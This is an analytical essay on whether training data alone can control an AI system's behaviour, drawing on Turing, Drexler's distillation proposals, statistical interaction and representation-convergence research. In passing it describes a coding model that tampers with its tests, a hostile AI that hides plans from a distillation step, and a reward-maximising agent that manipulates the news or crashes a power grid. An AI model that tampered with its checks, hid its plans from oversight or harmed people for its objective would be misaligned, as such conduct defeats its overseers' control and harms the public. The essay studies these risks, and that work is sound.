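# Learning ability and training content: can a system's behaviour be controlled through its data alone?

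## Learning ability, training content and interaction

In machine learning, a program acquires its abilities from examples and feedback instead of having a programmer write them in by hand. Any such system needs both an ability to learn and material to learn from. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe assume that the ability to learn, however great, does not favour any particular behaviour, and that what a system does depends on what people teach it. If so, developers can control a system's behaviour by controlling its data. Otherwise, the same carefully checked data might produce a well-behaved system in one case and a dangerous one in another.

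Drexler (2015) set out an explicit version of the idea in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed having a very capable AI system produce the smallest program that could still learn in an open-ended way, then teaching that near-empty program only the specialised knowledge its job required. He thought it was already normal in machine learning to separate knowledge from the ability to learn, since a deep learning system can have a compact specification and get most of its content from gigabytes of data. He also pointed to infants, who have a general ability to learn language but start out knowing no particular grammar or vocabulary.

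### What counts as the learner

Most leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units loosely modelled on neurons. The connections between units have strengths, called weights. During training, the network repeatedly takes in an example and produces an output, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. After enough rounds, the weights hold patterns that nobody programmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a network that has seen enough nineteenth-century romantic poetry to recognise a new poem in that style and to write one.

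Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. For example, a developer might train a general model on a large collection of radiological images to make it better at handling such images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each of which receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from checking whether the answer is correct.

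The reward function is the rule that turns what happened into that score. For example, a model learning to write code might earn a point whenever its program passes the tests. A different rule might give the same point but subtract two if the model has tampered with the tests. If the model passes by tampering, it scores 1 under the first rule and −1 under the second, so it could learn opposite lessons from the same attempt.

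The learner is everything in place before a given stretch of training: the architecture (how the units connect), the size, the learning rule, the objective or reward function, and the starting weights. Training content is the examples, experiences and feedback that the learner then receives. An individual score counts as content, while the rule that produced it belongs to the learner. The boundary shifts as training proceeds. During pretraining, the trillion examples are content, but by the time training on the radiology images begins, whatever pretraining left in the weights is part of the learner. Whether a behaviour came from the learner or the data can therefore be answered only for a specified stretch of training.

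The distinction between training content and learner also applies to people. When a parent teaches a child to share, the content is the instruction, praise and scolding, and the learner is the child, with an inherited nervous system shaped by earlier experience. Sotala, writing about AI systems that learn human values by reinforcement, relays a worry about teaching an AI to share. Human sharing rests partly on a genetic predisposition to reciprocal altruism (helping those who are likely to help back), and an AI without that predisposition may not form the concept that a child would. Sotala replies that the concept-learning mechanisms in the human brain might be fairly simple, in which case engineers could copy them. That may be so, but copying them would change the learner, so it doesn't resolve the worry about relying on content alone.

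### Three claims under one name

Separability is the claim that people can choose training content to control behaviour without considering which learner receives it. The claim has at least three versions, which differ in strength.

- A developer can specify the learner and the data apart from each other.
- The effects of learner and data do not interact: replacing one dataset with another changes behaviour by the same amount in every learner.
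- Vetted content suffices: once people have checked the content properly, behaviour will be acceptable whatever the learner.

The first claim is true and almost trivial, since a training script specifies the network and the dataset separately, and anyone can edit either. Drexler's remark about current practice supports this claim but doesn't by itself support the other two, because things chosen separately may still interact.

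The third claim, that there is some content on which every learner behaves well, is false as it stands, since a learner whose weights never change will behave as it did at the start, however good the content. A fair reading limits the claim to learners that master the material. Even then, it is far stronger than the claim that for every learner there is some content on which it behaves well. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but not the reverse. Suppose one learner misbehaves 5 percent of the time after dataset A and 50 percent after dataset B, while for another learner these figures are reversed. Each learner has a dataset that suits it, but neither dataset suits both.

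If the stronger statement is true, developers could vet a body of data once and reuse it for each new model. If only the weaker one is true, they would have to search for safe data again whenever the learner changed, because data that was safe for the old learner might not be safe for the new one.

A related claim, neutrality, is that more learning capacity makes behaviour neither safer nor less safe when training content is held fixed. Learning capacity here means how much, how fast and how generally a learner can acquire new skills, as opposed to what it can already do. Neutrality could hold even if differences in reward function or architecture mattered a great deal, because it concerns only learning capacity, while separability concerns every property of the learner.

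On the knowledge thesis, training content determines what a system knows and can do, while on the disposition thesis it determines what the system tends to do and aim at. The knowledge thesis is appealing for facts that nobody could work out by reasoning. As Drexler pointed out, no learner, however able, can guess the vocabulary of Chinese, so a system that has met no Chinese, directly or indirectly, will not speak it. This argument does not support the disposition thesis. Two radiology models might read scans equally well after the same training but differ in whether they flag a doubtful shadow. Evidence for one thesis is often weak evidence for the other, yet arguments for separability tend to shift from the knowledge thesis to the disposition thesis.

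### Two learners, two datasets

Learning ability and training content interact when the effect of changing the content depends on the learner. Suppose two learners each train on two datasets, and testers record how often each resulting system behaves badly.

| Case | Learner 1, data A | Learner 1, data B | Learner 2, data A | Learner 2, data B | Interaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
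| Parallel | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| Diverging | 10% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 40 |
| Reversed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | −20 |

The last column is the effect of moving from A to B in learner 2 minus the effect in learner 1. In the parallel case, the move lowers the score by 10 points in both learners, so the interaction is zero. In the diverging case, it lowers learner 1's score by 10 points and learner 2's by 50, so the interaction is 40.

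Vetted content may not suffice even when there is no interaction. If a developer accepts any rate below 25 percent, both datasets in the parallel case pass with learner 1 and fail with learner 2. If the two learners differ only in capacity, neutrality fails here too, because the second does worse on identical data. The parallel case does preserve the ranking, since A beats B with both learners. Conversely, content can pass with every learner despite interaction, as everything in the diverging case does under a very lax limit of 85 percent. The second and third strengths of separability are therefore separate claims, and support for one doesn't carry over to the other.

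Whether a dataset has the "same" effect on two learners depends, however, on the scale used to measure it. The parallel case shows no interaction in percentage points, but it does show one in odds, the number of bad outcomes for each good one. Dataset B raises learner 1's odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and learner 2's from 3/7 to 2/3, a factor of about 1.56. On the odds scale, learner 1 therefore looks more sensitive than learner 2.

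Statisticians have long known about this. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define interaction as a failure of effects to add up, and call an interaction removable if a change of scale makes them add up. They illustrate the ambiguity with a study of lung cancer by Gustavsson and colleagues. Compared with people who had neither exposure, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people who had worked with asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times the risk. If the effects multiplied, the last figure should have been about 221. If they added, it should have been about 31, which is not significantly different from the observed figure. The two causes can be described as acting independently or as interacting negatively, and Berrington de González and Cox note that there is rarely enough biological knowledge to decide between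 the two descriptions.

The purpose of a study can decide which scale to use, though. Gustavsson and colleagues wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. That question depends on the number of extra cases, so the additive scale is the natural one, and on that scale the workers gained about as much from stopping as anyone else. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) reports a consensus among epidemiologists in favour of additivity for judging biological interaction too. AI safety looks similar, because someone who deploys a system across a million conversations cares about the number of bad ones, and a difference of 10 percentage points is 100,000 conversations whichever learner is involved. That is a reason to prefer percentage points. Reporting odds ratios isn't a mistake,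 but it may lead to a different conclusion from the same data.

Even in the diverging case, a change of scale could in principle remove the interaction. Using the reciprocal of the fourth root of the rate would nearly do so. But nobody could say what a value on that scale meant, and Berrington de González and Cox warn against sacrificing interpretability for additivity.

In the reversed case, A is the better dataset for learner 1 and the worse one for learner 2. No change of scale can remove this reversal, because any rescaling that keeps larger rates larger will leave the effect of B positive in one learner and negative in the other. Reversals are relatively rare, but they do occur in real data. In the Million Women Study in the United Kingdom, one type of hormone-replacement therapy was associated with 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and 0.67 times the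 risk in obese women. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors on the additive scale* (2020) suggests that reversals may become more likely as more factors are involved, and a training run has many factors.

A reversal is the worst result for separability, because even the ranking of datasets then changes with the learner. Averaging over learners doesn't help. Berrington de González and Cox call the average over both sexes meaningless in another example they discuss, where high coffee consumption was associated with about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease in men and no clear change in women. A dataset's average effect over many learners might likewise not describe any learner that anyone intends to deploy.

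### Norms of reaction

Biologists met this problem in the debate over nature and nurture, and they illustrate it with a graph called a norm of reaction. The graph plots an outcome against some feature of the environment, such as temperature, with a separate line for each genotype (an organism's genetic make-up). *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) shows three patterns. Flat lines mean that this feature of the environment makes no difference. Parallel sloping lines mean that genotype and environment both matter and their effects add. Lines that cross mean that neither genotype has the higher outcome in every environment.

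The table above can be drawn as a set of such graphs, with learners in place of genotypes, training content in place of temperature, and the rate of bad behaviour on the vertical axis. On the strict reading of the disposition thesis, content alone determines behaviour, so the lines for all learners would coincide.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) that when causes interact, there is no sensible way to say how much of an outcome is due to each. If two men each lay bricks, we can compare their contributions to a wall by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show how much of the wall each man built. Researchers instead measure what share of the variation among individuals goes with variation in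 each factor. Lewontin objected that this result holds only for the mix of genotypes and environments in the sample.

In the parallel case, changing the learner shifts the misbehaviour rate by 20 points and changing the dataset shifts it by 10. Each factor's variance is proportional to the square of its shift, so the learner accounts for 80 percent of the variance and the data for 20 percent. Suppose the testers replace dataset B with a much worse dataset C, on which the two learners misbehave 50 and 70 percent of the time. The learners still differ by 20 points, but the data now account for 80 percent of the variance and the learner for 20 percent. The shares change because the testers sampled a wider range of data, not because either learner changed.

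The problem is worse when the lines cross. Lewontin describes two genotypes that respond to warmth in the same direction but at different rates, so their response lines cross in the middle of the temperature range. If most of the population lives in the cold, an analysis of variance will find a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction. Over the whole range, however, genotype has no overall effect and the interaction is strong. A small measured interaction is therefore poor evidence that effects add up in general. Lewontin allows an exception when the lines are parallel, because the difference between them is then the same at every point and the sample doesn't distort it.

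Lewontin had little data on how often norms of reaction are parallel. He redrew results by Dobzhansky and Spassky on the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures. A few genotypes did badly at every temperature, and most of the remaining lines varied and crossed. These results cover one trait in one species, so they reveal little about neural networks. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, also objects that Lewontin's examples blur the effects of a factor with the factor as something one can measure. The objection applies to training data too, because "dataset B" is only a label, and a proper norm of reaction would need a measurable quantity on the horizontal axis, such as the proportion of flawed examples.

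A developer can copy an untrained network and train the copies on different data, which makes machines much easier to study than people in this respect. Lewontin thought reaction norms for complex human traits were impossible to measure because nobody can raise the same person twice.

By his reasoning, if data explain nearly all the differences among a group of models, that may be only because the models were otherwise much alike. Even if the learner explains nearly all the differences, new data might still change the models' behaviour, just as a metabolic disease may be treatable even when the variation in it is wholly genetic.

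### Separability and the orthogonality thesis

Separability is easy to confuse with the better-known orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis says that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

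The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, whereas separability is about which agents a given course of training will produce. A narrower version of orthogonality, set out in the paper behind the LessWrong post *arguing orthogonality published form*, is about construction. It holds that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very broad range of goals. This implies only that some way of building the AI leads to each of those goals, not that the same data would lead there from every starting point.

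Either orthogonality or separability could be true while the other is false. If every pairing of intelligence and goal were possible but two learners drew different goals from identical data, orthogonality would hold and separability would fail. Orthogonality would be false if every sufficiently intelligent mind came to care about human welfare, whatever its training. Vetted content would then suffice for all such minds, but only because the content of their training made no difference.

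Orthogonality also does not establish that intelligence is neutral, or that adding more of it is harmless. Different combinations of intelligence and goals can all be possible without being equally likely, just as height and shoe size are correlated even though some tall people have small feet. Bostrom made this point in a footnote and added that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence.

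## The argument for separation

The plan to build an ability to learn first and supply the content afterwards is almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a human in a written conversation, and he guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Sixty people working at his own pace of a thousand digits a day might write it in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. To get there faster, he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

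Turing traced an adult mind to its initial state, its education and whatever other experience it has had. He hoped that the initial state was simple, and suggested that a child's brain might be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. A program that imitated a child's brain would then be easy to write, and teaching it would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

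The comparison with a blank notebook suggests separability in its strongest form, because a notebook has no influence on what people write in it. But Turing's design also included a built-in response to reward and punishment. A punishment signal makes whatever happened just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes it more likely. Because a teacher can convey very little through rewards alone, Turing added a second channel for orders in a symbolic language. If the teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine already holds that everything the teacher says is true, it can derive an instruction to do its homework. Turing stipulated that the machine must be built to carry out any well-established instruction automatically. Without that link, a machine could record the same order and draw the same inference but not do the homework.

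The order and each reward are training content, while the response to reward and the link from instruction to action are part of the learner. Turing therefore left the teacher to supply most of the machine's knowledge, but built some of its tendencies into the design.

Turing also didn't expect to choose the design and the teaching independently. He called the two very closely connected, and expected an experimenter to teach one child machine, see how well it learned and then try another, much as evolution tries out mutations. This is a search for machines that learn well, so it doesn't show that equally good learners would draw different lessons from the same teaching. But it does mean that people would judge a learner by the results of teaching it. Turing thought a teacher would often know very little about what went on inside the machine, and so could hardly judge it by inspection, but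 could still predict its behaviour to some extent.

### Removing knowledge from a learner

In his 2015 report, Drexler assumed a more worrying situation, in which AI systems could already design better AI systems, nobody understood how they worked inside, and people would use them anyway. He also assumed that nobody yet knew how to control a superintelligent agent, a system that pursues goals in the world and is far more capable than people. People may still be able to limit what such a system could contain, even if they can't read its contents.

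His tool for this is an improvement operator:

`Improve(base AI, object AI, metric) → new AI`

The base AI rewrites the object AI so that the result does better on the metric. If the metric is general task performance, the new AI is smarter than the old one. Drexler pointed out that people could put in a different metric, and he chose description length, which is the amount of information it takes to write a program down. He then had the initial AI work on its own program:

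`Improve(initial AI, initial AI, shortest description that still passes the tests) → distilled AI`

The tests measure how well a program performs after it has studied a suitable curriculum. Suppose a program takes up 600 megabytes, of which 500 are English vocabulary, and every test begins with lessons that teach the vocabulary. The initial AI deletes the vocabulary, because this shortens the program without lowering its scores. It keeps a routine for finding grammatical patterns, because without it the program would fail even after the lessons. The result is the smallest general learner that the initial AI could construct with the resources it had.

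The choice of tests therefore determines what counts as knowledge and what counts as ability. If the lessons were in English but none of them taught English, the distilled program would have to keep its English. Drexler expected it to keep roughly what universities call the formal sciences, such as logic, mathematics and statistics. It could drop history, most of biology, and the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities like the mass of the electron.

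He left open how to measure description length in practice. One option he mentioned is to let a program call algorithms from a ready-made library, so that even a long algorithm adds only the length of its index number. People would then have to vet the library too, since a program could keep anything from it with almost no increase in description length.

Drexler also expected distillation to remove plans, because a specific plan for acting on the outside world has to include a lot of information about that world that a general learner doesn't need to pass its tests. This is a good argument about plans, but an aim can be much shorter. "Make this number as large as possible" fits on one line, whereas a plan to rob a particular bank requires detailed knowledge of the bank. Pressure for brevity could remove the plan and leave the aim, which might lead to a new plan once the system had learned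 about banks.

Drexler considered another objection, that a hostile AI might hide plans inside structures that the tests require. He replied that the distillation could rebuild those structures in a compact form, and that nobody has to understand a needlessly complicated structure to discard it. But in his scheme the initial AI does the rebuilding, so the procedure works only if that AI is already safe enough to perform the task as specified. Drexler dealt with this by assuming that the ability to improve AI arrives before dangerous agency, or that developers can make this happen by returning to an early saved version and redeveloping it along another path.

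### Building a useful system from specialists

A nearly empty learner is of little use by itself. In Drexler's scheme, developers first give it general material on how to learn, then copy it and teach each copy a single specialism. He used the term "knowledge metering" for controlling what the system is taught. The approach is attractive because people can audit a curriculum even when they can't interpret the resulting network.

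The tasks also carry information. A system that designs parts for a thousand customers could learn a good deal about them. Drexler proposed saving a checkpoint of the specialist's state after teaching and restarting from it for each new task, so that the specialist keeps nothing from earlier tasks. This also prevents it from improving with practice, so he allowed a looser policy under which the system may keep finished products in a standard form, such as theorems or circuit designs.

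He added a secondary distillation after teaching, in which developers compress the specialist again and this time test it only on tasks from its own field. This can remove leftover general knowledge and even the ability to learn. The very capable learner would then exist only during teaching, and the deployed system would be fixed.

Drexler's main example of combining specialists is a system for engineering design. Suppose an engineer wants a lighter wing for a hypersonic aircraft. She talks and sketches with an interface program that handles her language and the vocabulary of her field, and it turns the conversation into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator converts these into a formal, almost purely physical description of the problem, and flags requirements that are ambiguous or contradict each other. Another program translates the flagged requirements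 into terms the interface can present to her.

The engineering programs receive only the formal description. Design generators propose wings, and evaluators use a simulator to score them against physical constraints. A curator stores designs that are both new and good in a catalogue, which the generators can search next time. The system thus learns from experience by accumulating designs, and the engineering programs never need to learn anything about the person who asked for the wing.

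One of Drexler's two main reservations was that a learner may infer things nobody taught it, so an audit has to cover what follows from the curriculum as well as what is in it. He thought the limits of such inference would be clear in some fields, but might be "extraordinarily hard to judge" for informal knowledge of the world. This matters in the example of the hypersonic wing, because a learner could infer something about who wants the wing, and why, from its performance requirements.

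Drexler's other reservation is that safe parts can make up a dangerous whole. Narrow specialists are useful because people can combine them into something broader, but a broad enough combination could have the capabilities that the scheme was meant to prevent. He wrote that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves, and that even the design system might carry unacceptable risks, because working out means to an end is a continuum from circuit design to strategic planning. FHI, the institute that published the report, also described the range of safe applications as an open question.

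### Learning capacity and competence

In the engineering system, learning and acting happen at different times. Drexler later turned this separation into an argument. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that such definitions confuse the capacity to learn with competence, which is what a system can already do. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can do little yet. They would also call an expert intelligent if the expert could solve hard problems brilliantly but no longer form long-term memories. In machines the separation is routine. An agent trained by reinforcement learning keeps using its skills after the rewards stop, and each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece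 of software.

Drexler (2018) had already called learning and competence "dissociable components of intelligence" in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk given before the report of the same title. *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, a later essay from his newsletter, repeats the comparison between the child and the adult with amnesia, and proposes that developers control what a system learns, test the result and only then deploy it. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) adds that a definition of intelligence requiring both learning and performance would wrongly exclude human infants and models whose weights no longer change.

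The separation is valuable for safety. If a system stops learning before its release, users get the same system that the testers examined, and it can't pick up new habits by storing what happens during use.

The examples show, though, that learning and acting can happen at different times, and the trained agent that acts without reward is good evidence that competence doesn't require continued learning. They don't show that the way an agent learned, including its reward function, has no effect on what it tends to do. The coding model from the earlier example earned a point for passing its tests even when it had tampered with them. If training has made tampering more likely, the model may keep tampering after developers switch the rewards off, because the habit is now in its weights.

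### What Drexler defends

Drexler's firmest claims are about information, and they amount to the knowledge thesis with an allowance for inference. In the 2019 report, he argued that information absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs. He allowed that inference can blur this boundary, but only within limits, since nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. He thought this held for systems at any level of intelligence.

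By then, Drexler no longer relied only on keeping systems ignorant. A good translation program may need to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, because people want to translate texts that mention them. He argued that such a program could still be safe because its only task is to translate text. He expected limits on training resources to reinforce this focus, since abilities that don't help with translation would use some of them up. He compared this to a race car, which can't carry a busload of passengers, and said that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route.

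That prediction depended on developers setting bounded tasks and penalising unneeded abilities. However, after broad pretraining, a single large language model can translate, write code and plan a journey. The argument may still hold under the original conditions, but it doesn't describe how the most general systems now acquire their abilities by default.

Drexler has been more cautious about what systems aim at. He argued in 2019 that human-like skills do not imply human-like goals, which is a point about what is possible. In the same work he described a reinforcement-learning system with full internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from falling share prices. The danger comes largely from the objective, which is part of the learner, so selecting training examples more carefully would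 not obviously remove it.

Drexler's 2025 essay comes closest to the disposition thesis. He argues that evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, whereas training selects weights that reduce errors on tasks, so AI systems have no built-in drive for self-preservation by default. They can still behave as though they had one, because their training text is full of people who want to survive and gain power. Drexler considers this learned behaviour easier to change than a basic drive. If text were its only source, choosing the text would be a powerful way to control it. But in a note he also lists reinforcement learning, architectural choices and economic pressure as possible sources of goal-directed behaviour, and he recommends architectural limits and governance alongside changes to training. He therefore mainly defends the knowledge thesis and doesn't claim that training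 content alone determines a system's goals.

### The argument in six premises

The general argument for separability draws on ideas from Turing and Drexler, but neither stated it in full. The version below is a reconstruction, and Drexler qualifies several of its premises.

1. The data settle which behaviour a system learns.
2. The lesson needs no special drives in the learner.
3. The ability to learn carries no content of its own.
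4. What the trainer leaves out stays out.
5. More learning capacity means that the system learns the same lesson better.
6. The trainer chooses the content.

The conclusion is separability, for learners of any capacity.

Premises 1 and 6 form the core of the argument. If the data determine the behaviour and the trainer chooses the data, then the trainer determines the behaviour. The other premises are meant to rule out ways the learner might change the result.

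Premise 1 is more useful as a claim about what the examples demonstrate than when read strictly. If data settled behaviour for every learner, drives and capacity could alter nothing, and some of the other premises would be redundant. If ten thousand scans show radiologists flagging doubtful shadows, any learner that masters the material should learn to flag doubtful shadows. (Some practitioners have since made the related claim that data matter more than the algorithm.) But if every flagged scan also came from the same hospital, the examples would fit two rules, "flag doubtful shadows" and "flag scans from this hospital", and premise 1 would hold only if all learners chose the same one.

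Premise 2 concerns what a lesson needs in order to affect behaviour. It implies that lessons in sharing would produce the same tendency to share in an AI system as in a child, despite what the child inherits. Drexler's account of imitation partly supports the premise, since a model can apparently pick up goal-directed behaviour from text without any evolved drive. Turing's homework example counts against it, because the order to do homework has no effect unless the machine is built to turn instructions into action. A defender could reply that this link is a standard part of a learner and not a special drive. The premise would then apply only to learners with the standard parts, and someone would have to specify what those are.

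The argument needs both premises 3 and 4 because they rule out different sources of unvetted content. Premise 3 rules out content the learner has before training starts. If the learner already contains a habit or a body of knowledge, vetting the new data will not reveal it. Drexler tried to make premise 3 true by using distillation to remove such content, and researchers have since tried to remove knowledge from trained models. Premise 4 rules out content that appears later. Drexler acknowledged that even a learner that starts out empty might work out a missing fact from the facts it receives.

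These two premises and premise 6 reasonably support the knowledge thesis when a system can't infer what its data leaves out. They support the disposition thesis much less. Leaving out facts about banks may prevent a system from planning a robbery, but no similar omission guarantees that the system will flag a doubtful shadow or refrain from tampering with a test.

Premise 5 introduces neutrality into the argument by extending the conclusion from one learner to more capable ones. It is intuitive, because a better student who reads the same textbook usually makes fewer mistakes. Drexler makes a similar claim about a structured organisation of AI systems in his 2025 essay: "In every role, the smarter the system, the better." However, he is describing systems with limited authority and resources, under human oversight, and premise 5 has no such conditions. It also fits awkwardly with premise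 4, because a more capable learner can infer more from the same material and so may recover some of what the trainer left out. If premise 5 is false, developers would have to vet their content again with every increase in capacity.

Premise 6 describes the trainer's position, whereas the other five describe how learning works. Even if those five were true, people would lack control if nobody had chosen the content. Drexler's specialists satisfy premise 6 by design, since people audit each curriculum and a restart erases whatever a task has revealed. A system that searches the web for its own training material, or that keeps learning from the results of its actions, does not satisfy it in the same way. Its designers choose where it begins, but its behaviour helps determine which examples it sees next.

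## Evidence that data outweigh the learner

Drexler mainly defended the knowledge thesis, but other writers have argued that data largely determine an AI system's values too. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argued that for a sufficiently capable AI, nurture (the training data and procedure) matters more than nature (transistors, the transformer architecture used in most language models, and gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights). He imagined an AI whose training resembles a human childhood in all the relevant ways, perhaps with a loving family, other children to play with and a wider society to join. Viteri thought most people in AI alignment would still expect this AI to have an alien mind.

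Viteri listed several objections: language models fresh from pretraining seem alien, computers run faster than brains, and brains learn in a more decentralised way. He replied that pretraining plus reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison, because a brain also combines a learning system with a steering system, and he expected this combination to produce a fairly convincing human. In an online guessing game at the time, about 30 percent of people couldn't tell after two minutes whether they were talking to a person. Since a con artist would pass the same test, this is some evidence that models can imitate people but very little evidence about their values.

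He thought a more serious objection was that people and AI systems differ in so many ways that any similarity would be a coincidence unless something selected for it. Viteri answered that functionality selects for it, because few conceivable minds work well and the ones that do tend to be alike. The most competent AI systems use much the same architecture, and accurate image classifiers tend to form the same internal features, such as detectors for curves.

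Viteri argued that this holds for values as well as concepts, because values are built out of concepts. An AI that maximised paperclips would need a concept of a paperclip for its goal to point to, and he saw no reason why selection would shape the AI's concepts but not which of them its goal points to. He even expected octopuses that had invented transformers to have reasonably human values by then, because they would first have needed chip factories, global supply chains and cooperation on an enormous scale.

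The step from cooperation to human values is the weakest part of the argument. Viteri acknowledged that a civilisation of paperclip maximisers might coordinate very well internally, and he left this step for a later essay. He also thought that selection for good values would come too late, because fast hardware could let an AI destroy people before it became wise. Alignment researchers would therefore have to act as good parents in the meantime.

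The octopus example is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training content controls a system's behaviour. The octopuses arrive at human values without a human upbringing, so if the example is right, capable minds converge on the same values whatever they are taught. Viteri's case for careful upbringing depends on the period before they converge.

Viteri's "nurture" also includes the training procedure, including the objective or reward function, which is part of the learner. The same childhood could teach different things under different objectives. A program that learned to predict the next frame in videos of family life might learn a lot about how children play without developing any tendency to play. Viteri could therefore be right about nurture even if the disposition thesis is false.

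### Why more data might drown out the learner

Viteri also appealed to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat systems with hand-built knowledge. He pointed out that reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a language model will write about it than studying the model's weights. He didn't expect GPT-3 to behave very differently from a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, trained to the same error rate. The Rome example is convincing, but it concerns what a model knows, and reading Roman history won't help predict whether the model will flatter a user who gets the dates wrong.

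James Betker, who had trained many generative models at OpenAI, made a similar claim in a 2023 blog post. He thought that large enough models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge to nearly the same behaviour, and that architecture mostly affects how efficiently they get there. He based this on his experience, not on a controlled comparison.

Some people in online forums argue that training data also shape an AI's motives, and that the algorithm matters less as datasets grow. They say an AI can learn values the same way it learns everything else, and has plenty of material because people love to discuss values. They add that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. On this view, developers who fully controlled the data and gave frequent rewards could prevent many bad objectives from forming.

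Statistically, a larger dataset reduces the learner's influence, but only on questions that its examples help to answer. Suppose one learner starts out indifferent between rule A and rule B, while another favours B by 1,000 to 1, and each training example is twice as likely under A as under B. After 20 examples, the evidence favours A by about a million to one, so even the second learner now favours A by roughly 1,000 to 1. But if every example were equally likely under both rules, even a billion examples would leave the two learners as far apart as they began.

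Under Jacob Cannell's universal learning hypothesis, people learn all significant mental algorithms, from adding numbers to courtship. In support, he estimates that the synapses of the adult cortex and cerebellum can store about 10¹⁵ bits, whereas the genome holds about 10⁹, so the genome can't specify most of what an adult brain contains. However, he counts the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits as innate.

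This exception matters a great deal for the disposition thesis. The million-to-one ratio shows where most of the detail comes from, but an aim can be very short, as with Drexler's distilled programs, and changing a reward from positive to negative takes a single bit. Cannell's hypothesis therefore supports the knowledge thesis much more than the claim that data alone determine what someone wants.

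### Do different learners form the same representations?

Viteri and Betker both predict that different networks will come to resemble each other inside. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening, and that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. To compare two networks, they found an image's k nearest neighbours on each network's map and calculated the fraction that the two maps shared. If k is 10 and the maps share four neighbours, the image's score is 0.4. The final score is the average over all the images.

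"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training datasets. The models that did well on a range of other visual tasks had similar internal maps of which images were close together, while the weaker models' maps varied more. The paper then used Wikipedia images and captions to compare vision models with language models. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely in which items they placed close together.

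Huh and colleagues offered several explanations. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that must do many tasks. A large model can also represent more functions than a small one, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best solution. Two small models might each miss it and reach different solutions. *Contextures* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this explanation, in which networks approach a set of functions that doesn't depend on their architecture as they get larger.

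The size of the effect is in dispute because large networks can look similar by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two sources of error. Many similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this baseline rises with the network's width, which is the length of the lists of numbers it uses as representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances to match well by luck.

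Gröger and colleagues measured the effect of chance by repeatedly shuffling one network's inputs, so that its items no longer matched the other network's, and recalculating the similarity score. When they counted only similarity above this chance level, most of the apparent convergence in global measures disappeared. Similarity in which items are neighbours remained, but similarity in the distances between them did not. Neighbour overlap was less affected by chance to begin with, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, regardless of the network's width. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, that is 1 percent.

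*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons confused the question of whether similarity is local or global with the question of whether it concerns relationships or distances. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), that work found that larger models also agree more on a global skeleton of links between items, but much of the agreement is about which items are linked, not how long the links are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as "the same" representation. With a permissive enough definition and a small enough sample, almost any two wide networks match.

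*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the middle layers of different models. On one common measure, the type of architecture predicted similarity better than the company that built the model or the origin of its training data did. Another measure, neighbour overlap, gave no clear answer, so this is only modest evidence that the learner outweighs the data.

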